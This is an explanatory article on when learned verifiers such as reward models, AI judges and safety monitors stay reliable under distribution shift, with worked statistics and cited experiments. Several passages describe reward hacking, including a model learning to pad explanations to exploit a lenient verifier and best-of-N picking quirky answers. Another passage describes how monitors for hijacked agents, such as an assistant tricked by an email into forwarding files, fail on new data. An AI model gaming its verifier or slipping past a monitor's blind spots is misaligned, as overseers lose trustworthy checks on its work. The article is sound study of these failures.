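# Knowing when a learned verifier can be trusted under distribution shift

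## Learned verifiers and the ways their data can change

A learned verifier is a trained model that scores or judges the outputs or actions of another system, most often another AI model. Given a context (a question, task or user request) and a candidate (an answer, piece of code or action), it returns a score. Developers use learned verifiers because human checking is slow and expensive, and mechanical checks, such as answer keys and unit tests, exist for only some tasks. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, ties a learned verifier's credibility to its accuracy, its calibration and how well it handles data unlike the data it was trained and tested on.

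A reward model is a verifier trained on preferences or correctness labels to give responses numerical scores. A homework app might generate eight solutions to an algebra problem, score each with a reward model and show the student the highest-scoring one. An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade a response or to choose between two. Scientific conferences could use one to check reference lists, because authors who write with AI sometimes cite papers that do not exist. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests language models on this task. A monitor is a classifier that watches a system's inputs, outputs or internal states and raises an alarm. If an AI assistant reads an email containing hidden instructions to forward private files, a monitor may catch the unusual sequence of actions that follows.

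Verifiers' scores inform several kinds of decision. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for reward models: picking the best of several answers, filtering the data that will train the next model, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A judge's flag can start the process that gets a paper rejected. A monitor's alarm can block an action or escalate the case to a human analyst. In all these uses, the verifier's known error rate comes from one set of labelled cases, the source data, while the decisions concern other cases, the target data.

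### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It depends on a threshold, which determines whether a score such as 0.7 counts as a verdict of "correct". Ranking is the ability to give better candidates higher scores. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer outscores a randomly drawn wrong one. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Calibration is how closely scores match the share of answers that are correct, so about 70% of the answers that score about 0.7 should be correct.

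A verifier can rank answers well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUC stays the same, but an answer with a well-founded score of 0.7 now gets 0.49. Conversely, a verifier that gives every answer the average success rate as its score is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank the answers. Training on preferences does not ensure calibration. As Liu and colleagues note, the standard loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, so adding 100 to every score would not change the loss.

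*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for coding agents, which are language models that edit a software repository on their own. The reward model reads the record of an attempt and answers YES or NO to whether it solved the task. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The paper compares two early versions on the test that developers normally use, in which an agent makes many attempts at a task and the verifier picks one. Verifier A improved results by 4.7% and verifier B by 4.5%. When each verifier then served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent improved smoothly with A, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

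Picking one attempt out of many tests only whether the top score goes to a good attempt, whereas reinforcement learning uses all the scores. B's AUC was 0.095 lower than A's, and its expected calibration error was about three times as large. This last measure, ECE for short, sorts verdicts into bins by score (ten bins in SWE-RM) and compares, within each bin, the mean score with the share of answers that were in fact correct. It then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the cases:

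ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct − mean score|

Suppose a verifier scores 100 answers. Sixty fall in a bin with a mean score of 0.9, but 36 of them, or 60%, are correct. The other forty fall in a bin with a mean score of 0.3, and 12 of them, or 30%, are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

The SWE-RM comparison does not isolate calibration as the cause of the collapse, because A and B also differed in training data and ranking. Shum and colleagues also offer a derivation in which a calibrated reward gives the agent, on average, the same update as the true correctness label would. This conclusion is too strong, because the verifier with one constant score is calibrated, yet an agent learns nothing from it. The experiment does show that a verifier's success at picking the best candidate is little evidence about the rest of its scores.

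The citation judges also show that accuracy and calibration are separate properties. Kim and colleagues tested twelve language models with the same prompt on a benchmark of genuine and fabricated references. They treat an ECE below 0.05 as excellent and one above 0.2 as unreliable. In runs from May 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of the genuine references, the lowest rate of the twelve, but it caught fewer than half of the fabricated ones and had an ECE of 0.297. Claude Sonnet 4.6, run in September, wrongly flagged 16%, caught 92% and had an ECE of 0.041. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration in modern networks can worsen even as classification error falls.

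### What can change between test and use

Suppose a conference tests a citation judge on last year's submissions and uses it on this year's. Let x be a reference as it appears in a submission and y its true label, genuine or fabricated.

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the chance that a given input has a given label stays the same. For example, authors may cite more recent work this year than last, while each reference is as likely to be genuine as an identical one was last year. The judge's error rate can still change, because errors are rarely spread evenly over inputs. Kim and colleagues found that most of the models they tested flag too many papers published after their training data end. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of older genuine papers and 40% of newer ones. If the share of newer papers rises from 10% to 50%, its overall rate of wrongful flags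 rises from 8.5% to 22.5%.

Under label shift, the share of each label changes, but the cases within each label look the same as before. For example, fabricated references might go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 without becoming harder or easier to spot. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of a pneumonia outbreak, which does not change the signs of the disease but makes a cough much stronger evidence of it. Because the probability of a label given the input changes, a correction for covariate shift, which assumes this probability is fixed, would give wrong results. If the new share of each label is known, Bayes' theorem gives the right adjustment.

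Conditional shift is a change in the relation between input and correct label. For example, if a conference decides that a real paper cited with the wrong venue now counts as a fabrication, the correct labels for some references change even though the references stay the same. This matters for citation judges because conferences have not agreed on what counts as a fabrication. When Kim and colleagues re-scored the references that cite a real work inaccurately, a different verifier ranked first. *Shift Happens* (2021), which calls this kind of change concept shift, describes it as generally hard to adapt to because the relation has changed in an unknown way.

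Unlabelled target data cannot show which of these has happened. If the judge flags twice as many references this year, there may be more fabrications, or more recent papers that it misjudges. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) formally states that, under its assumptions, no amount of unlabelled target data can distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues note that correcting a classifier from unlabelled cases is impossible without some assumption about how the data change. They suggest assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift when the input causes the label. Hijacking an assistant causes its odd behaviour, so label shift is a natural starting assumption for monitors.

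Verifiers face two further changes that an X-ray classifier does not. One is a change in the model being judged. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges to pick the correct one of two answers to the same question, both written by the same model. Some judges learned from the answers of older, weaker models, and others from those of newer models. The older models solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems at the first attempt, and the newer ones solved 42–50%. On the maths problems, every judge trained on the older answers did worse on the newer ones, across three base models and three training methods. Retraining on newer answers always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

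With one exception, the judges trained on newer answers did worse on the older, weaker ones than on the newer, so familiarity matters even if strong models' mistakes are harder to see. Nearly all the judges also lost accuracy on questions absent from their training. A verifier's calibration also depends on the model it judges. In Shum and colleagues' tests, an earlier verifier called SWE-Gym had an ECE of 0.164 on one coding agent's attempts, 0.223 on another's and 0.283 on a third's.

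The other change is that a person or an algorithm optimises against the verifier. An author can rerun the citation judge and edit the reference list until no flags remain. Reinforcement learning does the same to a reward model automatically, and picking the top-scoring answer of many is a mild version of it. As the number of attempts grows, it becomes more likely that an unusual failure gets a mistakenly high score and is selected. Some of the SWE-RM verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples made worse choices as they got more attempts to choose from.

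Real deployments bring several changes at once. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained monitors on one benchmark of hijacked agents and tested them on another that had different tools, tasks and attacks and defined a successful hijack differently. None ranked the new cases better than chance, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.52. Choosing the monitor with the best score on the source benchmark does not protect against such changes, because the monitors' ranking reversed when the share of tool calls involving familiar tools fell below about 50%.

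### Rare harms and false alarms

Label shift can make a monitor's alarms much less reliable even when the monitor itself hasn't changed, which surprises people who have seen only its test scores. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1 case in 100 is harmful, then among 10,000 cases it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 90 of its 189 alarms, or 48%, are right. If only 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, it catches 9 of the 10 harmful cases and flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only 8% of its alarms are right.

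In general, if a share π of cases is harmful and the monitor flags a share t of harmful cases and a share f of harmless ones, the precision, meaning the share of alarms that are right, is

precision = πt ÷ (πt + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, the share of flags that are correct depends mainly on the false-alarm rate f. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used this argument to conclude that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in intrusion detection. The argument also applies to AI judges. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a language model that labels posts for a violation that occurs in 0.1% of them. Even if the model wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable posts, about half of the posts it flags are acceptable.

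Benchmark results don't show how far precision falls when harmful cases are rare, because benchmarks contain so many of them. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal samples, between 16% and 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied the share. The AUC doesn't show the fall either, since it compares harmful with harmless cases regardless of how many there are of each. One of their own monitors had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions attacked, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. The citation judge's precision would also fall. Slightly over half of the references in the HALLMARK development set are fabricated, and about 87% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags on that set are right. If only 1 reference in 100 were fabricated, with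 the same rates of detection and wrongful flags, about 5% of its flags would be right.

The formula assumes that t and f stay constant when π changes. This is the label shift assumption, and it can fail. Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of harmless sessions that look suspicious. Precision varied threefold, from 0.039 to 0.117.

### Exchangeability and split conformal prediction

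Some statistical methods use a verifier's past errors to give a guarantee about its error on the next case. The most widely used is split conformal prediction. It needs a calibration set of labelled cases held back from training, and it assumes that these cases and the new one are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes a sequence as exchangeable if it is "equally likely to appear in any order". Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement. For a verifier, exchangeability means that shuffling the new case in among the calibration cases would not change their joint probability distribution.

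Suppose a reward model predicts the grade, from 0 to 1, that an expert would give an answer. The procedure runs as follows:

- Collect n answers that an expert has graded and that played no part in training.
- For each, compute the error, the distance between the predicted and the actual grade.
- Choose α, the rate of misses to tolerate, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
- Take the error ranked ceil((n + 1)(1 − α)), where ceil means rounding up to a whole number.
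- Give each new answer an interval that reaches that far above and below its predicted grade.

If α = 0.2 and the nine errors are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 0.45, the rank is ceil(10 × 0.8) = 8, and the eighth-smallest error is 0.40. When the model predicts a grade of 0.55 for a new answer, the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

The guarantee follows from counting. The new answer's error is unknown, but under exchangeability it is equally likely to take any place in the order of the ten errors. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is at most 0.40. This holds however good or bad the reward model is, though a bad one produces large calibration errors and hence wide intervals. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, show more generally that coverage,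 or how often the interval contains the truth, is at least 1 − α and, when there are no ties among the errors, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With only nine calibration errors, 95% coverage requires the tenth-smallest error (ceil(9.5) = 10), which does not exist, so the only valid interval is the whole scale. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration cases. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. By the formula that Angelopoulos and Bates quote, coverage at α = 0.2 varies between sets of nine with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. They suggest using around 1,000 cases, at which a 90% target typically yields coverage between 88% and 92%.

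Coverage is also an average over inputs. If 90% of cases come from group A, where the intervals always contain the truth, and 10% come from group B, where they never do, coverage is still the promised 90%. A reward model could likewise meet its coverage target while failing on every question in a subject such as organic chemistry.

Distribution shift breaks the exchangeability assumption that the counting relies on. If the model whose answers are under review is replaced, perhaps 40% of the verifier's errors on the new answers exceed 0.40. The interval still extends 0.40 either way, but it now contains the expert's grade 60% of the time. The calculation doesn't reveal this because it uses only the old answers. Optimisation also breaks exchangeability, since an answer chosen for having the highest score of 32 does not come from the same distribution as the calibration answers. Weighted conformal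 prediction can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration errors on inputs that are more common in the target data.

Using a verifier in a new environment raises three separate questions. The first is whether the input is unfamiliar, meaning that the calibration data held few cases like it. The second is how often the verifier is wrong on such inputs. A verifier can still perform well on data it wasn't trained on. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor trained on neither of their benchmarks, and it reached an AUC of 0.930 on the benchmark where the transferred monitors did no better than chance. The third question is whether the system should accept the verdict, abstain when confidence falls below some threshold, or defer to a stronger model or a person. The answer depends on the consequences of each action as well as the error rate. A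 monitor whose alarms are right 8% of the time may be well worth running if each alarm takes an analyst ten seconds, but not if each alarm suspends a customer's account.

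## A reward model that favours unfamiliar answers

One possible safeguard is to measure how much each input differs from the training data, and to trust the verifier less when the difference is large. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tried this on a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Their dataset contained texts, two summaries of each text, and a record of which summary people preferred. The reward model had learned from English data, so they created unfamiliar inputs by machine-translating the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

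The reward model's verdict on a pair of summaries is right if it gives the higher reward to the one people preferred. The model's confidence in that verdict depends on the gap between the two rewards, r₀ and r₁, and equals e^r ÷ (e^r₀ + e^r₁), where r is the higher of the two.

| Text | Summaries | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
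| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

The reward model's accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points with unfamiliar summaries, but by only 2 points with unfamiliar texts. Calibration got worse with translated summaries and slightly better with translated texts. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Accuracy fell less than they expected even when the text to be summarised was complete gibberish, which suggests that the reward model scored summaries largely independently of the texts they summarised.

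A few random changes to the summaries reduced accuracy more than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original English. The better calibration is weak evidence that the model can be trusted, because a verifier that only guesses can also be well calibrated.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

To detect unfamiliar inputs, LeVine and colleagues borrowed the energy score, a measure designed for classifiers:

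S = −log(e^r₀ + e^r₁)

A classifier produces one number for each class, and training makes that number larger for inputs that resemble the class's examples. If all the numbers are low, the input resembles none of the classes and S is high. LeVine and colleagues replaced the class numbers with the two rewards. The resulting score had an AUROC of 0.73 for detecting translated summaries and 0.63 for translated texts. In both cases, a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified about 71% of the other.

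Rewards differ from class numbers in ways that affect the energy score. Preference training fixes only the differences between rewards, so two reward models can agree on every comparison and still produce different energy scores. The score also moves the wrong way when a reward is mistakenly high. For example, rewards of 1 and 0 give S = −1.31. If a flaw in the model raises the first reward to 5, S drops to −5.01, which makes the pair look more familiar. A system that picks the answer with the highest reward needs protection from this kind of error.

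Even a detector that perfectly identified the translated pairs would not separate the reward model's right verdicts from its wrong ones. The model still judged about 66% of pairs with translated summaries correctly, and it misjudged about 28% of pairs entirely in English. Rejecting all the translated pairs would therefore discard about two right verdicts for each wrong one and leave the errors on English pairs in place. The model can misjudge an input even if similar inputs were common in training, because the pattern it learned may not hold for that input. For example, if people preferred long answers throughout the training data, the model will overrate a long, bad answer even though long answers are familiar.

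Later tests found failures without any change of language. Singh and colleagues' judges lost accuracy on newer models' answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports a much larger failure in another OpenAssistant reward model. When it chose the best of 512 answers to a set of reasoning questions, only 1.7% of its choices were correct, compared with up to 17.3% when it chose among fewer answers. The questions and the model writing the answers had not changed, so the shift came from the selection itself.

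### How choosing the best answer shifts the data

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose that one answer in 500 contains a quirk, such as a long and confident but irrelevant derivation, and that the reward model scores these answers above any sound one. With one sample, a user sees the quirk 0.2% of the time. With 512 samples, the chance that at least one answer contains it is 1 − (499/500)^512, or about 64%, and the user sees it every time that happens. A labelled test set of ordinary answers would contain almost no such cases, so the reward model could still score well on it.

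The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that best-of-N might return, take the ratio between its probability under best-of-N and its probability in a single draw. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-N returns. For best-of-N it has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

To see where this comes from, let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. In a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest of N draws, its density is N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 draws must all score lower. The log of the ratio is therefore log N + (N − 1)·log u. Under best-of-N the average of log u is −1/N, which gives the formula. (This assumes that no two answers tie.)

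With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.19 nats for two samples, 1.84 for 16 and 5.24 for 512. The reward model does not appear in the formula, so a good one and a bad one cause the same amount of shift at a given N, but the good one shifts the output towards better answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising a language model against a learned reward model affects the quality of its answers. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the true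 reward.

The true reward first rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N, the gain in true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak comes at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

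Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β·log d), and needed much more divergence to reach the same reward, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Making the language model five times larger hardly moved the peak.

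Random error in the rewards would not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the small model's score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward. Picking high scores partly selects for high noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but the true reward still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution, though they offer this as an interpretation and did not test it separately. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Their smaller models also shared an architecture with the model that defined the true reward, so human judgements might diverge from a reward model's scores in other ways.

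### How much optimisation the training data can support

Since more comparisons give a better reward model, they should also allow more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a share p of the answers relevant. The training data are M comparisons between pairs of answers, and the choice of pairs does not depend on the rewards or on the prompts that come later. If the divergence from the original language model is at most K, then no method can gain more than

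σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms are separate limits. K applies because a small departure from the original model can raise the reward only by a limited amount, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The other term applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. On average, about 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt, and the highest of n draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2·log n) above the mean.

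Extra data raises the ceiling on the gain slowly, because the second term grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that term from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N, the divergence is about log N − 1, so N can grow at most in proportion to M. Their proven guarantee is weaker. For a well-chosen set of comparisons, a suitable reward model achieves a gain of the same form, but with log(p√(2M)) as the data term, so N would grow only with the square root of M.

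Their experiments treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. For each amount of data M, they tried up to 8,192 samples per prompt and recorded the highest true reward. In the main test, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) fit better than log M by a statistically significant margin.

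These results support the claim that the achievable gain grows slowly, but they do not directly test the rule for setting the budget. The experimenters found each peak by looking at the true reward, which a developer cannot do. They also added data by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit may come partly from the greater variety of prompts. The formula describes an upper limit that levels off as K grows, so it does not predict how far quality falls past the peak when the reward model is flawed.

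### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers

Limiting N protects against bad answers by giving up some good ones. Yu and colleagues propose a method called caution, which keeps N large and instead lowers the reward of each answer that looks unusual. It adapts an idea from reinforcement learning, where programs that explore a game receive a bonus for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly. The prediction error serves as a sign of novelty. Caution turns the bonus into a penalty:

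- Have the language model answer a set of training questions. The answers need no labels.
- Run each question and answer through the reward model and record its internal features at an intermediate layer (the tenth, in the main experiments).
- Train a second, simpler network to predict these features.
- For a new answer, compute the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. Call this α.
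- Subtract λα from the reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and return the answer with the highest result.

The second network learns to predict features only for the kind of answer it was trained on, so its error should be larger on other kinds. "Familiar" here means similar to the language model's own usual answers, not to the reward model's training data, which Yu and colleagues did not use.

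They trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They then tested caution on new GSM8K problems, the harder maths problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote the answers. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct choices at the best N and then at N = 512.

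| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised peak accuracy. It worked at a range of strengths: accuracy at N = 512 was 80% or 81% when Yu and colleagues gave the penalty 60% or 80% of the weight and the reward the rest. The choice of features mattered more than the weight. Accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75% when the predictor was trained to predict the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's features.

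Choosing the predictor with the lowest training error would not have produced the best detector. The most elaborate predictors had about half the training error of the simple ones but gave slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to powerful predictors also learning to reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers, so that their error no longer distinguishes these answers from familiar ones.

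On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward altogether worked best. Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward model relied on superficial signs of quality when the questions were too hard for it, and that the familiarity score at least didn't do this. Their examples point to a more specific cause. The GSM8K prompt included an instruction to put the final answer after four hash signs. The reward model often favoured long, step-by-step answers that didn't follow this instruction, while the familiarity score favoured answers that did. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

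Format probably accounts for much of the result on BigBench-Hard too. Many of its tasks are multiple-choice, and random guessing on these would score far above 1.7%, so the reward model was likely choosing answers in a form that the automatic grader did not accept. A predictor trained on properly formatted answers would avoid these even if it could not tell good reasoning from bad. If that is what happened, the familiarity score worked because familiar answers happened to be correctly formatted, and it would not help in choosing between two well-formatted answers with different conclusions.

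The BigBench-Hard result also shows how hard it is to choose λ. At N = 512, adding the reward to the familiarity score cut accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%, so the best weight for the reward was close to zero, unlike on GSM8K. Finding the best weight required correct answers from the new task, and a developer who has enough of those can measure the reward model's accuracy directly.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each answer is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and both the true reward and the learned reward are weighted sums of these numbers. The two rewards agree on a limited set of directions. The true reward gives no weight to the other directions, but the learned reward does, so plain best-of-N loses the same fraction of the gain from a perfect choice at every N. If this spurious part of the learned reward varies as much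 as the true part, that fraction is 1 − 1/√2, or 29%. With a suitable penalty, the lost fraction shrinks towards zero as N grows. But the proof assumes that the predictor's training answers lie entirely within the directions on which the rewards agree. By definition, then, the reward model makes mistakes only about unfamiliar answers, whereas real reward models also make mistakes about ordinary ones.

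### Ensembles and the errors they share

Another way to express doubt about a reward is to train several reward models and see whether they disagree. (Conformal intervals are an alternative.) Developers have combined the scores of such an ensemble in several ways: by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers all three:

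r̃ = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the members of the ensemble, r is a member's reward, and β controls the degree of pessimism. The formula is the solution to a game in which an opponent lowers the average by shifting weight towards the ensemble's low scores, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the original ones. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the weights almost unchanged and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the result approaches the lowest score. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β).

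Suppose that eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6. The formula gives 0.18 with β = 1 and −0.68 with β = 0.2, which is closer to the two low scores. The variance version gives −1.18 at β = 0.2, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues note this weakness but still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. Even the variance is hard to estimate from so few models, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five.

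Now suppose that all ten members give a wrong answer a reward of 1. The average of e^(−1/β) is then e^(−1/β), so r̃ = 1 for every value of β, because the formula subtracts from the average reward only when members disagree. Members that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same preferences are likely to share errors, such as overrating long answers. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues that found such shared errors. In those experiments, taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike. Hahami and colleagues' own work is purely theoretical, so it does not show which β works in practice.

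A different form of pessimism restricts the language model instead of the reward. If training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, its answers should stay similar to those the reward model was trained on. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this can backfire. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of preferences, with a penalty for departing from the original model set at three different strengths. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and compared the ensemble's reward with accuracy on GSM8K.

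Their measure of damage is the amount by which the relative gain in reward exceeded the relative gain in accuracy, summed over training. It was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest. The most conservative model's answers were the closest to the reward models' training data, as measured by their internal features. Yet the ensemble disagreed most about these answers, so two reasonable measures of unfamiliarity gave opposite results.

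The evidence that conservatism caused the damage is weak. Three settings can be ordered in six ways, so the reported order would arise by chance one time in six, and the paper's claim of significance at the 5% level cannot be right. The gap between reward and accuracy was negative for most of training, but the damage measure counts only the moments when it was positive. The proposed mechanism is that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, but the three models had almost the same entropy, which measures this variety. A proof in the paper's appendix also implies that entropy should rise with the penalty, not fall. The penalty in the second stage of training increased with the setting from the first stage, so the experiment cannot show which stage caused the damage. The results are a reason to test conservative training before relying on it, but not a reason to avoid it.

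### Auditing the verifier before training

Most of these experiments judge a reward model by the final answers it leads to. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward of every explanation a model writes. The task concerns access rules like those that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for the program to check them all.

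The language model has to cite the features that explain why the rules allowed or blocked a request. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient set. Recall is the share of a minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites, using whichever set gives the highest share. The true reward is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), minus small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

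Arunkumar and colleagues then built flawed verifiers that resemble those in common use. One checks only whether the stated decision is right, and another checks whether the cited features are sufficient to determine it. If three features determine a decision and an explanation cites these and five others, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1 and its true reward is 0.55. The sufficiency verifier gives it the maximum score, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added.

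Before training anything, they audited each verifier on texts whose citations they controlled, including faithful, incomplete and padded explanations. They measured the selection error, which is the chance that the verifier scores the worse of two texts higher when their true quality differs, with a tie counting as half an error. They also measured the signed gap, which is the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward. It is positive for an optimistic verifier and negative for a pessimistic one.

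They then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters against each verifier for 150 steps. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the table shows two final values, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error in the audit | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
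| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

Training against the sufficiency verifier taught the model to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the verifier's final score was 0.940, although the true reward had fallen to 0.667. The recall verifier, which also ignores precision, had the same effect. The decision-only verifier gave almost every explanation the same score, because almost all of them stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

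Random misreading of features made the reward noisier without favouring any particular bad behaviour. Verifiers that got the level of the reward wrong but the order nearly right did little or no harm. One of these was an AI judge. An audit on the access rules used in training suggested it would do little damage, with a selection error of only 0.090 and a slightly negative gap. The run ended at 0.865, about level with the exact verifier's average of 0.871. The experimenters had informally expected the model to exploit the judge, because at the start of training it gave the model's explanations 0.884 on average when their true reward was 0.731.

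Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the pattern in a formula:

damage ≈ c × s × u

Damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier. The selection error is s, and u is the share of training steps that produce an update, which a short trial run can estimate. The constant c was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For example, the recall verifier and the one that misreads 15% of features had similar selection errors and did similar damage, but half of the recall verifier's steps produced no update. An optimistic verifier does more harm per update because it rewards a bad habit that the model can learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly withholds credit from good answers.

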